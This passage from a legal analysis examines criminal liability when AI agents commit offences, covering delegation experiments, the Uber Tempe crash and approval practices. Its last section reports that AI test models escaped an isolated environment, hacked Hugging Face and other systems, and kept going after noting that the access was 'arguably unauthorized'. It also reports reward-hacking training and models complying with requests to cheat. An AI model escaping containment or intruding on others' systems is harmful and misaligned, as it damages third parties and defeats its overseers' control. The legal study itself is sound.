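The director fits the perpetration-via-another model because she uses the system to commit a crime she has planned. Under the natural-and-probable-consequence model, Hallevy would hold people who were merely careless liable only for offences of negligence. If someone set out to commit one crime and caused another, he would hold them liable for the second as if they had intended it. That is severe, and it departs from the *Model Penal Code*, which requires a particular state of mind for each element of an offence.

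For direct liability, Hallevy's *The Basic Models of Criminal Liability of AI Systems and Outer Circles* equates knowledge with receiving and processing information, and intent with having a goal and acting to achieve it. Hallevy does not think the system's guilt should excuse the human, so both could be convicted. He presents all three models of liability as compatible with existing definitions of criminal law. This is doubtful for direct liability, since current law does not treat an AI model as a person.

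Coco objects to the innocent-agent comparison even when the human plainly intends the crime. He writes that an AI system is not used like an instrument because "it *is* an instrument", so he would convict the human as a direct perpetrator, as if that person had pulled a trigger. In his example, a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data for an enemy's targeting system so that it identifies hospitals and refugee shelters as military targets. The enemy's forces use the system without knowing this and hit civilian areas.

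This example is less clear than the trigger comparison suggests, because the enemy soldiers who deploy the system are deceived people. A court could find that the specialist acted through them, and it would not have to decide anything about the machine. Coco's argument is stronger when no other human is involved, as in the example of the freight-company director who works alone with her model.

His critics could still point out that the model, unlike a gun, chose how to hit its target. It found the login page and worked out how to exploit it, and the director may not have understood either step. Coco himself quotes a definition under which a direct perpetrator "physically fulfils" every material element of the crime, which sounds like a strange description of a woman who typed sixty words.

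In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet. It spread by several methods, including guessing passwords, and disabled many computers he had not individually chosen. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for intentionally accessing computers without authorisation. The court treated the worm's intrusions as his own access, without relying on the idea of an innocent agent. A modern AI model can choose from far more methods than the worm could, but the decision shows that a court can convict a person directly for access his software obtained without further instructions.

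Hallevy and Coco may disagree less than their labels suggest. In *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, Hallevy accepts that there was no real difference between a robot and a screwdriver while people used robots as mere tools, but he thinks more advanced systems are no longer mere tools. Coco thinks they still are, at least for now, but he calls the choice between direct and indirect perpetration "not particularly consequential", because the human is a perpetrator in either case.

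### The limited case for punishing AI

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) examines whether punishing an AI system itself could ever make sense. It opens with the Random Darknet Shopper, a program that two Swiss artists gave a weekly bitcoin budget to buy random goods from an illegal online market. The artists exhibited its purchases in a gallery, including ecstasy pills and a scan of a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized its computer and the purchases in January 2015. They later returned everything except the drugs, and nobody faced charges.

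Prosecutors could have considered charges against the artists, who had created the program and paid for what it bought. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in "hard AI crimes", such as harm from a system that many people built, none of whom did anything criminal. They argue that convicting the system could formally condemn the harm to the victims, and that the prospect of losing a valuable system could make developers and owners more careful.

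Critics could object that a system without a guilty mind does not deserve punishment. Abbott and Sarch reply that criminal law already convicts corporations, though based on their employees' states of mind, and sometimes convicts people without proof of a guilty mind. They also suggest that a system's goals and its use of information might one day support something close to a finding of intent.

Even so, Abbott and Sarch conclude that punishing AI is not justified. It would require radical changes to the law, and treating AI systems as legal persons could encourage claims that they should have rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* considers similar alternatives, including new offences of creating a danger, and also favours regulation.

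Punishing a model also raises practical problems. Hallevy suggests that deleting an AI system would be equivalent to a death sentence, and taking it out of use for a period would be equivalent to imprisonment. But if a court deleted one copy of a freely downloadable model, every other copy would keep running. If the purpose is to make a developer more careful, fining the developer would do this directly, without a trial of its software.

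### Where the label could matter

The choice of label matters when a prosecutor has to rely on a particular statute. If the rule on innocent agents requires a "person", as the *Model Penal Code*'s does, the prosecutor can instead charge the director with committing the offence herself, as long as a person can commit that offence with a tool.

Treating the model as a tool would also simplify some offences that only people with a particular status can commit. Hefendehl describes a land-registry official who gets an outsider to make a false entry in the register. The outsider is not an official and so cannot be the perpetrator, and the official did not make the entry. Without a further rule, both would escape liability, so scholars have developed several theories to make the official a perpetrator, one of which relies solely on his official duty. If the official had a model make the entry instead,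 a court could say that he had made it himself using software.

Offences that require personal conduct are harder. A drunk man does not commit drunk driving when a sober friend drives him home. If he switches on his car's automated driving system instead, he might say that the system is like the friend, while a prosecutor would say it is like the steering wheel. Germany's Road Traffic Act treats the person who activates and uses such a system as the driver, even though he is not steering by hand, if the system still needs a driver ready to take over. Legislatures can answer the question for one activity without deciding what an AI system is in general.

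The label could also matter if the model detects the deception. Suppose the freight-company model records in its working notes that the director's contract is probably forged, then copies the customer records anyway. The director's lawyer might argue that the model was no longer an innocent agent, because it was not deceived, and that the director was not an accomplice, because the model cannot commit an offence. If both arguments succeeded, she would escape liability for the copying.

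They should not succeed. An agent can be innocent without being deceived. For example, an adult who sends a five-year-old to take somebody else's money can be guilty through the child, even if the child knows whose money it is. The German decision on the boy and his mother gives the lawyer a better argument, because it requires the adult to have actual control. He could argue that the director's control depended on her lie and ended when the model detected it. A prosecutor would answer that she still chose the target, approved the copying and could have stopped it. If the court followed Coco and treated the model as an instrument, it would not have to consider whether the model was deceived.

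A warning displayed at an approval point matters more than one in notes that nobody reads. The director learns nothing from it, since she invented the contract, but it could be decisive against the freight company's former IT manager, who honestly believes that his contract is still running. If the model displays a warning that the contract seems to have expired and he approves the next step without checking, a prosecutor could argue that he was reckless from then on, or even wilfully blind.

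## Vague goals and unread approvals: delegation experiments and the Uber test-car death

The freight-company director told her model which company to break into, and the lie she told it revealed what she knew. A more cautious director might give her model only a goal, such as higher profits, and let it choose the method. She might also approve its steps without reading them. Prosecutors would then have much less evidence of what she had in mind, and she might not have been entirely sure herself.

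### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more readily when they can leave the details to a machine. In a standard task, participants saw die rolls and reported each result, earning as many US cents as the number they reported. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

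The first study divided 597 people in the United States into four groups. One group reported the rolls without delegating the task. Another wrote rules telling a simple program which number to report for each possible roll. A third chose whether the program would learn from example reports that were honest, sometimes inflated or all sixes. The last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

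About 95 percent of the people who reported for themselves were honest. Among those who used a program, the figure was about 75 percent with explicit rules, 50 percent with examples and only 15 percent with the dial. In a second study of 801 people, those offered a program could choose to report for themselves instead. About half of them used the program, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study. Köbis and colleagues argue that the rates differ because a person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas a person who turns a dial does not.

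The 15 percent figure probably exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a participant who left it near the middle out of indecision counted as a partial cheat. But the main results held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so this classification cannot explain the whole difference.

In a third study, 390 people typed instructions for a human and for an AI model. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, and there was no clear evidence that they asked for more cheating from the model than from the human. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 percent. But about half of the people given such requests refused, even though refusing cost them money.

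The researchers then tried a task closer to tax evasion, in which people declared their earnings and a 35 percent tax went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing. Across both tasks, humans carried out 25 to 40 percent of the most dishonest requests. The most effective way to stop the models was to add an explicit ban on the specific lie to the end of the user's message. All four models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to what current ones would do. The differences between the dial, the examples and the rules are less likely to be out of date, because they concern what people choose to ask for.

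A laboratory task like this provides limited evidence about crime. The participants could gain only a few cents, they broke no law, and the researchers could see every roll. A real director may have far more to gain, but also has to consider the victim and the risk of prison.

The task also removed an ambiguity that would matter in court. The program could increase a participant's profit only by lying, so there was little doubt that someone who turned the dial to full profit wanted it to lie. A business can increase its profit in many lawful ways, so the same instruction from its owner is much weaker evidence that he wanted the program to break the law.

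### What "maximise profit" proves

A vague instruction does not make a person less guilty if he gives it in order to bring about a crime. Suppose the owner of a hotel-booking site tells an agent to "maximise profit" because he hopes it will break into a rival's computers and copy the rival's prices. He intends the break-in, even if he thinks it is unlikely to succeed and does not know how the agent would do it. If he had texted a business partner about this hope, the case against him would be nearly as strong as the one against the freight-company director.

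Without the text message, the vagueness could protect him. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, describe a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates further agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the user would probably escape liability for the copying, because his general request is no evidence that he knew about it or was wilfully blind to it. They propose that courts examine how the system pursued its goal, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and use this as evidence about the choices of the people behind it. Their example concerns civil law, and a criminal prosecutor would have to meet a higher standard of proof.

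Their user seems not to have expected any wrongdoing. It is harder to classify someone who expects wrongdoing but neither asks for it nor particularly wants it.

The US Supreme Court's wilful blindness decision, *Global-Tech v. SEB*, concerned a company in roughly this position. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply deep fryers for the American market. It bought a competitor's fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to search for patents but did not tell him about the copying, and he did not find the competitor's patent. The Court held that a jury could find that Pentalpha believed a patent very probably existed and deliberately avoided learning of it.

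The lower court had used a weaker test, under which "deliberate indifference" to a known risk counted as knowledge. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Supreme Court rejected that test because awareness of a risk amounts only to recklessness, and a person can be indifferent without doing anything to avoid learning the truth.

English law has a separate rule for results that a person foresees but does not want. In *R v. Woollin* (1998), a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of causing such injury. The House of Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter because "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness.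 A jury may find that a person intended a result he did not want only if the result was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he realised that it was.

This is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of knowledge, but in England it is a way of proving intention. Lord Steyn accepted that the test could lead to murder acquittals some people would find surprising. For example, a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of a disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain. He was discussing murder and noted that "intent" might have a different meaning elsewhere, although lawyers commonly use the test for other offences too.

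Recklessness is below that level. Since *R v G* (2003), English courts have generally treated a person as reckless if he is aware of a risk and taking it is unreasonable in the circumstances he knows about.

To see how these rules differ, suppose the hotel-booking owner does not secretly hope his agent will break the law. He starts it every evening with the instruction "maximise profit". Every night it signs in to a rival's booking system with a leaked password and copies unpublished room rates. The copying also overloads the system, which goes down for about an hour.

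Each morning the owner receives a report with a column showing where the agent found each price. On the third morning he notices rates he could not have obtained lawfully, thinks the agent has very probably broken in, and switches off the column. When he starts the agent again that evening, he meets the Supreme Court's test. American prosecutors could then use the test to prove he knew the later sign-ins were unauthorised, but not to prove he knew this about the first three. If the column had been off from the start and he had never switched it on, he would have taken no deliberate step, and the same suspicion would make him at most reckless.

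He doesn't want the outages, because customers who can't reach the rival's site are just as likely to complain to the hotels as to book through him. But each of the first ten nightly reports mentions an outage. When he starts the agent on the eleventh evening, he realises that another is virtually certain, and an English jury could find that he intends it. If outages had occurred on only two of the ten nights, he would be reckless, because he would be aware of a risk and a small increase in profit would be a poor reason for taking it.

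Under section 3 of England's Computer Misuse Act, recklessness about disrupting a computer is enough, but the defendant must also know that his act is unauthorised. The American hacking statute has a similar offence of recklessly causing damage, which applies only to someone who intentionally gained access without authorisation. An owner who honestly thinks that the rival permits the sign-ins is therefore not guilty of either offence, however careless he is about the outages. A vague instruction protects a director most under these offences, because it leaves prosecutors with little evidence that he knew about the unauthorised entry.

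### The death in Tempe

The hotel-booking owner at least looked at his reports. The best-documented prosecution of someone who failed to watch an automated system followed a death in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the road and the car and to take over in an emergency.

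The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

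The car detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such a situation and relied on the operator to intervene. The car did not alert Vasquez when that second began. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, and she took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

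Vasquez looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. In the previous three minutes or so, she had looked down 23 times. A television show was streaming to her account throughout the trip. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone. Whether she was looking at the show or the messaging program, she was not watching the road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

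Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, who then did both jobs. It also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its braking system avoided a collision in 17 of them. Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. The agency investigates accidents to prevent others, not to assign blame, so its conclusions are not findings of guilt.

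The local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county. In a letter dated 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, so her decision may not have been based on how difficult it often is to attribute a state of mind to a company. She returned Vasquez's case for further review and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family, according to Fortune (2019).

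Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. If she completed it, the court could reclassify the felony as a misdemeanour.

In Arizona, negligent homicide requires a gross failure to notice a risk of death, whereas endangerment requires recklessness. Vasquez therefore admitted a worse state of mind than the original charge required, although the offence was less serious. The admission is plausible, because a driver who keeps looking at a phone knows that she is not looking at the road. But her plea, like Doan's in Malaysia, was part of a bargain, and no jury decided what she had been aware of.

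### The nearest human and the duty to watch

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the nearest human when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to Elish, a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators put much of the blame on the operators, although a control panel light had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

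The Tempe case seems to fit this argument well. Many people at Uber had helped design the software and decide to use one operator, but only the operator faced a criminal charge.

But Vasquez had accepted a real duty. At the sentencing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Courts have long punished people for neglecting such jobs. In *R v Pittwood* (1902), an English railway gatekeeper went to lunch and left his gate open, and a train hit a cart on the crossing and killed a man. The gatekeeper was guilty of manslaughter because the railway paid him to keep the gate shut when trains were due. Uber had trained Vasquez for about three weeks, including scenarios with dummies as pedestrians, and its rules banned phone use. She had completed that route 73 times in self-driving mode.

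Elish's criticism should apply to a conviction only if the operator could not have prevented the harm. If Vasquez had been watching the road and the alert 0.2 seconds before the impact had been the first sign of danger, it would have been unfair to blame her. But the NTSB found that she would have had a clear view of Herzberg for more than five seconds. The question raised in the Arizona State Law Journal, whether it is reasonable to expect a backup driver to respond instantly, is a good one, but it applies only to the last second.

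Elish's argument is stronger as a criticism of the decision to prosecute only Vasquez. Uber had reason to know its operators did not always watch the road. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules, even though it seldom checked. Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that with only one person in the car, a crash was a matter of time. Vasquez's breach of duty does not refute that point, because an operator and a company can both be at fault for the same death.

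### Approving without reading

Approving an agent's next step is an act, because the click allows that step to happen. For most offences, prosecutors can therefore concentrate on the approver's state of mind. Vasquez had failed to act, so prosecutors in her case had to show that she had a duty to watch the road.

An unread approval makes little difference if the approver also set the criminal goal. The operators in the 2025 espionage campaign spent several minutes reading the model's findings before approving an attack. If one of them had approved the attack without reading the findings, he would still have intended the intrusion he had asked for.

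The approver may be someone else, however. Suppose the hotel-booking owner hires a night clerk to answer the phone and approve the agent's steps. In an eight-hour shift she receives 300 requests, or one every 96 seconds on average. She approves one of them, a request to sign in to the rival's system, without reading it.

Suppose she had read a similar request the night before, seen that the password came from a list of stolen ones, and installed a small program that clicked "approve" for her so that she wouldn't have to see any more. She would believe that more break-ins were highly probable, and she would have taken a deliberate step to avoid confirming it. Many courts would treat her as knowing that the sign-in was unauthorised.

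If a colleague had only mentioned that the agent sometimes tried passwords it should not have, and she kept clicking to approve because she wanted to finish a film, she would probably be reckless. Recklessness is usually not enough to convict someone of unauthorised access. It is enough for many offences of causing injury, so her position would be more serious if the agent controlled forklift trucks in a warehouse and she knew that it sometimes failed to stop for people.

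Someone who approves requests without reading them is reckless only if she is aware of a risk of the kind of harm that the offence covers. Knowing that she isn't reading is not enough. Every driver knows that not watching the road may kill someone, which is why Vasquez's glances at a phone were such strong evidence against her. But a clerk who approves software requests unread might think that the worst outcome is an overpriced advertisement.

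If she never thought of a break-in, but the request carried a red warning that any careful person would have read, she was negligent. Negligence is not generally enough for a hacking offence, but it can be enough for a conviction when somebody dies. A hospital pharmacist who approves an agent's changes to patients' doses without reading them could be guilty of manslaughter in England if the negligence was gross, the risk of death was serious and obvious, and a patient died as a result. Prosecutors would have to show that reading the request would have made a difference, as it probably would if the agent had written a dose ten times too high.

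The clerk may also have done nothing wrong. If the request contained only the words "sign in to partner site with saved password", and she had already seen fifty lawful requests with the same wording, she would have learned nothing by reading it. Or she might have had far too many requests to read. If the owner had told her that the approvals were a formality, and nothing suggested that the agent might break the law, it would be hard to call her negligent for believing him.

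Elish's argument applies best to this version, because the owner has obtained a human's approval without real supervision. Prosecutors should look at why he arranged the work this way. If he believed that the agent was very probably breaking in and hired the clerk to avoid seeing the requests himself, he was wilfully blind. If he wanted to save money and gave no thought to what the agent might do, he was at most negligent.

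Software usually records when each request appeared and when somebody approved it. A click half a second after a page of text appeared is good evidence that the clerk did not read it. This weakens any claim by prosecutors that she knew what the text said, but it helps their case if they can show that she had been warned about the agent. Even then, she could point to thousands of earlier clicks that had done no harm. The NTSB uses "automation complacency" to describe how people stop paying attention to a system that nearly always works. Such complacency explains why the clerk might have seen no risk, but it would not excuse her if she had seen one.

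### How lay people divide the blame

Jurors would often have to decide such cases, and their intuitions may not match the legal categories. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read a short story in which money was stolen by hacking bank accounts, then rate from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI system had each caused the loss and were to blame for it. The first experiment had 50 participants, and each of the next four had about 160.

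In the second and third experiments, Carro and Lagnado varied who gave the instruction and who decided to hack. The average blame ratings were:

| What happened in the story | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| The human asked for money, and the AI chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
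| The AI told the human to make money by hacking | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asked for money, and the human chose hacking | 94 | 26 |

The ratings for causation followed the same pattern. Participants rated a user who gave the explicit instruction as more of a cause than the AI that carried it out (82 against 62), which is close to the result a court should reach for the freight-company director. They blamed a user who asked only for money much less, about as much as a user whose AI had chosen both the goal and the method.

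The user in Carro and Lagnado's story had a harmless goal, and the story did not suggest that he expected a crime. Someone who gives the same instruction expecting it to lead to hacking is in a very different legal position, but a jury may see only the instruction. The vague dial in the die-roll experiments made it easier for participants to cheat, and the same vagueness could make a guilty user look more like the harmless one. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the guilty user expected, such as the deleted column in the hotel-booking reports.

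The results give Elish's argument mixed support. Participants were harder on a human than on an AI that had made the same decision, but they did not simply blame the nearest human. The story in the fourth experiment included the developer, which had either ignored its safety test results or failed to run the tests. Participants gave the developer a high causal rating in both versions. When the user had asked only for money and then left the system unsupervised, adding the developer significantly reduced the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. However, participants knew exactly what the developer had done wrong, whereas a real jury may never hear about a company that prosecutors have decided not to charge.

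Participants rated a short text individually, whereas jurors hear evidence, receive directions on the law and discuss the case. A judge would also tell jurors that they could not convict the AI. Their first impressions could still matter, because questions of causation often depend on common sense.

The way lawyers describe the system could also affect those impressions. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. This made little difference to how much participants blamed the user who had asked for hacking. But the user who had asked only for money received an average blame rating of 28, compared with 50 when the story had described a single AI. The two figures come from different groups of participants, so the exact difference is uncertain. Even so, the result gives the defence a reason to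 describe every component to the jury, and the prosecution a reason to describe the system as a single piece of software.

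## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and acts no human ordered

The owner of the hotel-booking agent ran it to make money from whatever it brought back. In July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted anything on those servers. It is much harder to say who, if anyone, is guilty of an intrusion that no human asked for.

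### The intrusion and later disclosures

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In one test, ExploitGym, a model has to find a weakness in software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models left that environment and searched for solutions to the test on outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

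The models began breaking into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Hundreds of agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI says it traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, and it announced this the next day.

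The same agents had also broken into an application run by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's models had accessed Australian government systems too.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, two of which had not noticed (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left some test environments connected. The models had therefore been given false information, though nobody had meant to deceive them. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, and Johnson lists Google among the companies whose models have carried out such hacks.

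### Official inquiries

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". His view would not prevent a prosecution, because American prosecutors do not need a victim's consent and the hacking statute does not require malice. The FBI declined to comment in July, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. By early December, no prosecutor seems to have announced a criminal charge against OpenAI or anyone who works there.

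State officials have acted mainly through civil investigations. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI in August, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. In *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, Baker (2026) reported in November that Delaware's Department of Justice had served another. By October, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection regulator, was reportedly expanding an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

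California sued OpenAI on 16 November under its law against unfair business practices. The state's lawyers allege that OpenAI "knowingly" developed models without adequate safeguards and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". Proving both allegations would not prove the state of mind that the federal hacking offence requires. The first is that OpenAI knew its safeguards were inadequate, not that it knew its models were inside Hugging Face. The second does not establish that OpenAI foresaw the attack, because a person can fail to foresee something foreseeable.

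OpenAI also faces a private lawsuit for a court order to stop its agents from hacking again. The company calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

### The missing intent to gain access

The Justice Department's rule for hacking cases, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. A defendant cannot enforce this rule in court, but it reflects the statute's requirement that access be intentional.

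For Hugging Face, the relevant facts are that the models were in its servers and that it had not agreed to this. If OpenAI's staff had known the models were there, they would have known at once that Hugging Face had not agreed. California's complaint and OpenAI give different accounts of how OpenAI found out about the break-in, but in both accounts it found out only days later. An operator in the 2025 espionage campaign, by contrast, had chosen the target himself and lied about having permission.

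Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at" a charge under the current statute. He also doubted that an amendment would help, because computer-crime laws are supposed to apply the same way whatever technology the offender uses.

Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a charge is more plausible. They point to the offence of recklessly causing damage and argue that running a skilled hacking model with its safeguards off, while it still has a link to the outside world, could be reckless. That may well be true, but the offence also requires intentional access, and recklessness about whether a model might break in does not meet that requirement.

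The cited court decisions have the same limitation, because the defendants meant their software to reach other people's machines, whereas OpenAI had meant its models to stay where they were. Robert Morris's worm spread without further instructions, but he had released it so that it would enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, a judge allowed a claim that Porsche's remote software update had damaged a car. Porsche had not intended any damage, but it had meant to send the update to the car.

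A prosecutor might look for the missing intent in how OpenAI trained the models. The company's investigation found that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their surroundings when the permitted tools did not work. This resembles a man training his dog to steal the neighbour's newspaper, except that the man wants the paper. If he instead rewarded the dog for every newspaper it brought because he believed they were all his own, he would have trained it to steal without being a thief. He could no longer rely on that mistake if he noticed the neighbour's name on a wrapper and kept rewarding the dog. OpenAI says it recognised the pattern only when it reviewed the training records after the attack. Evidence that someone had noticed it earlier and carried on would help a prosecutor considerably.

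### Ohm's comparison with an employee

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the summer's events. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's own confession.

The comparison works because American law holds companies responsible for their employees' crimes even when nobody in charge wanted a crime. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a hotel purchasing agent disobeyed his manager by threatening to stop buying from a supplier unless it contributed to a local association. The Ninth Circuit still upheld the company's antitrust conviction because he had acted within his job and for the company's benefit. If human testers at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, the company's instructions to stay off the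 internet might not have protected it either.

While agents were preparing to copy data from Hugging Face, one of them wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and continued to discuss the plan. If an employee had written that, it would be good evidence that he knew the copying might be unauthorized. Because a model wrote it, it is evidence of what a human knew only if someone read it, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have read it at the time.

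Ohm's comparison therefore shows that a company can escape criminal liability for work done by a model when it would be liable for the same work done by staff. Ohm seems to accept that this gap in the law exists. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he told the senators the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws. He pointed instead to consumer-protection law and civil claims for harm, and urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. He and Bailey therefore disagree less about the present criminal statute than the remark about an indictment suggests. The day before the hearing, its chair, Senator Josh Hawley, had announced a bill on liability for such attacks.

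### Whether repeated incidents create knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know its models could behave this way. He thinks that after a second, third or fourth incident, another one is "at a minimum knowing".

Each incident makes it harder for an AI company to claim it didn't know the risk. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). A company with that history can't say it never occurred to it that it might lose control of its agents, which makes recklessness much easier to prove.

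Under the *Model Penal Code*, knowledge would require awareness that another break-in was practically certain. Eighty losses of control would make another very likely if they occurred in a hundred tests, but not if they occurred in a million. Many may also have been minor, and the descriptions so far do not show how many involved a break-in at another organisation.

Even a very high total risk may not establish knowledge that a particular act will cause harm. A construction company that builds forty towers can be nearly certain that a worker will be badly hurt on one of them, but few people would say that it knowingly injures that worker. Similarly, a laboratory that runs thousands of tests may be sure that one will go wrong this year without knowing that today's will.

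The hacking statute also uses the word "intentionally". When a Senate committee revised the statute in 1986, it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, and explained that the conduct or result had to be the defendant's "conscious objective". On that reading, a laboratory could be practically certain that a break-in would happen and still not be guilty, because it hoped that it would not. Even if Kajunju's argument is right, then, a prosecutor might still be unable to prove the intent that the statute requires.

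### How a company acquires a guilty mind

OpenAI had some warnings before July. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating in ways they were not supposed to and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' communications or understand how much they mattered. The company has acknowledged that it could have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

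To convict a company, courts have to decide whose knowledge counts as its own. Under the main American rule, which was used to convict Hilton, a company is guilty if an employee commits an offence within the scope of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The employee can be junior, but he must have the required state of mind himself. An article on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' work, applies this rule to a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximise receipts without breaking the law. The agent starts using false billing codes. Prosecutors cannot easily convict the hospital of knowingly committing fraud, because none of its employees knew about the false codes.

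The same problem arises with OpenAI's warnings. The team in May and the staff on call in June may each have seen a serious risk. Anyone who did might have been reckless in letting the tests continue, and an American court could treat that recklessness as the company's. But for unauthorised access, prosecutors must show that an employee intended it, and the published accounts do not identify such an employee.

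English law traditionally required fault much higher in the company. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket charged full price for washing powder advertised at a discount, after the shop manager failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords held that his fault was not the company's because he was not part of its "directing mind and will", which in a large company usually means the board and a few top executives.

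Parliament relaxed this rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits a listed economic crime while acting within their authority. A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the company's activities, whatever their title. The list covers fraud and bribery but not computer misuse. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in 2025, proposed extending the relaxed rule to every offence.

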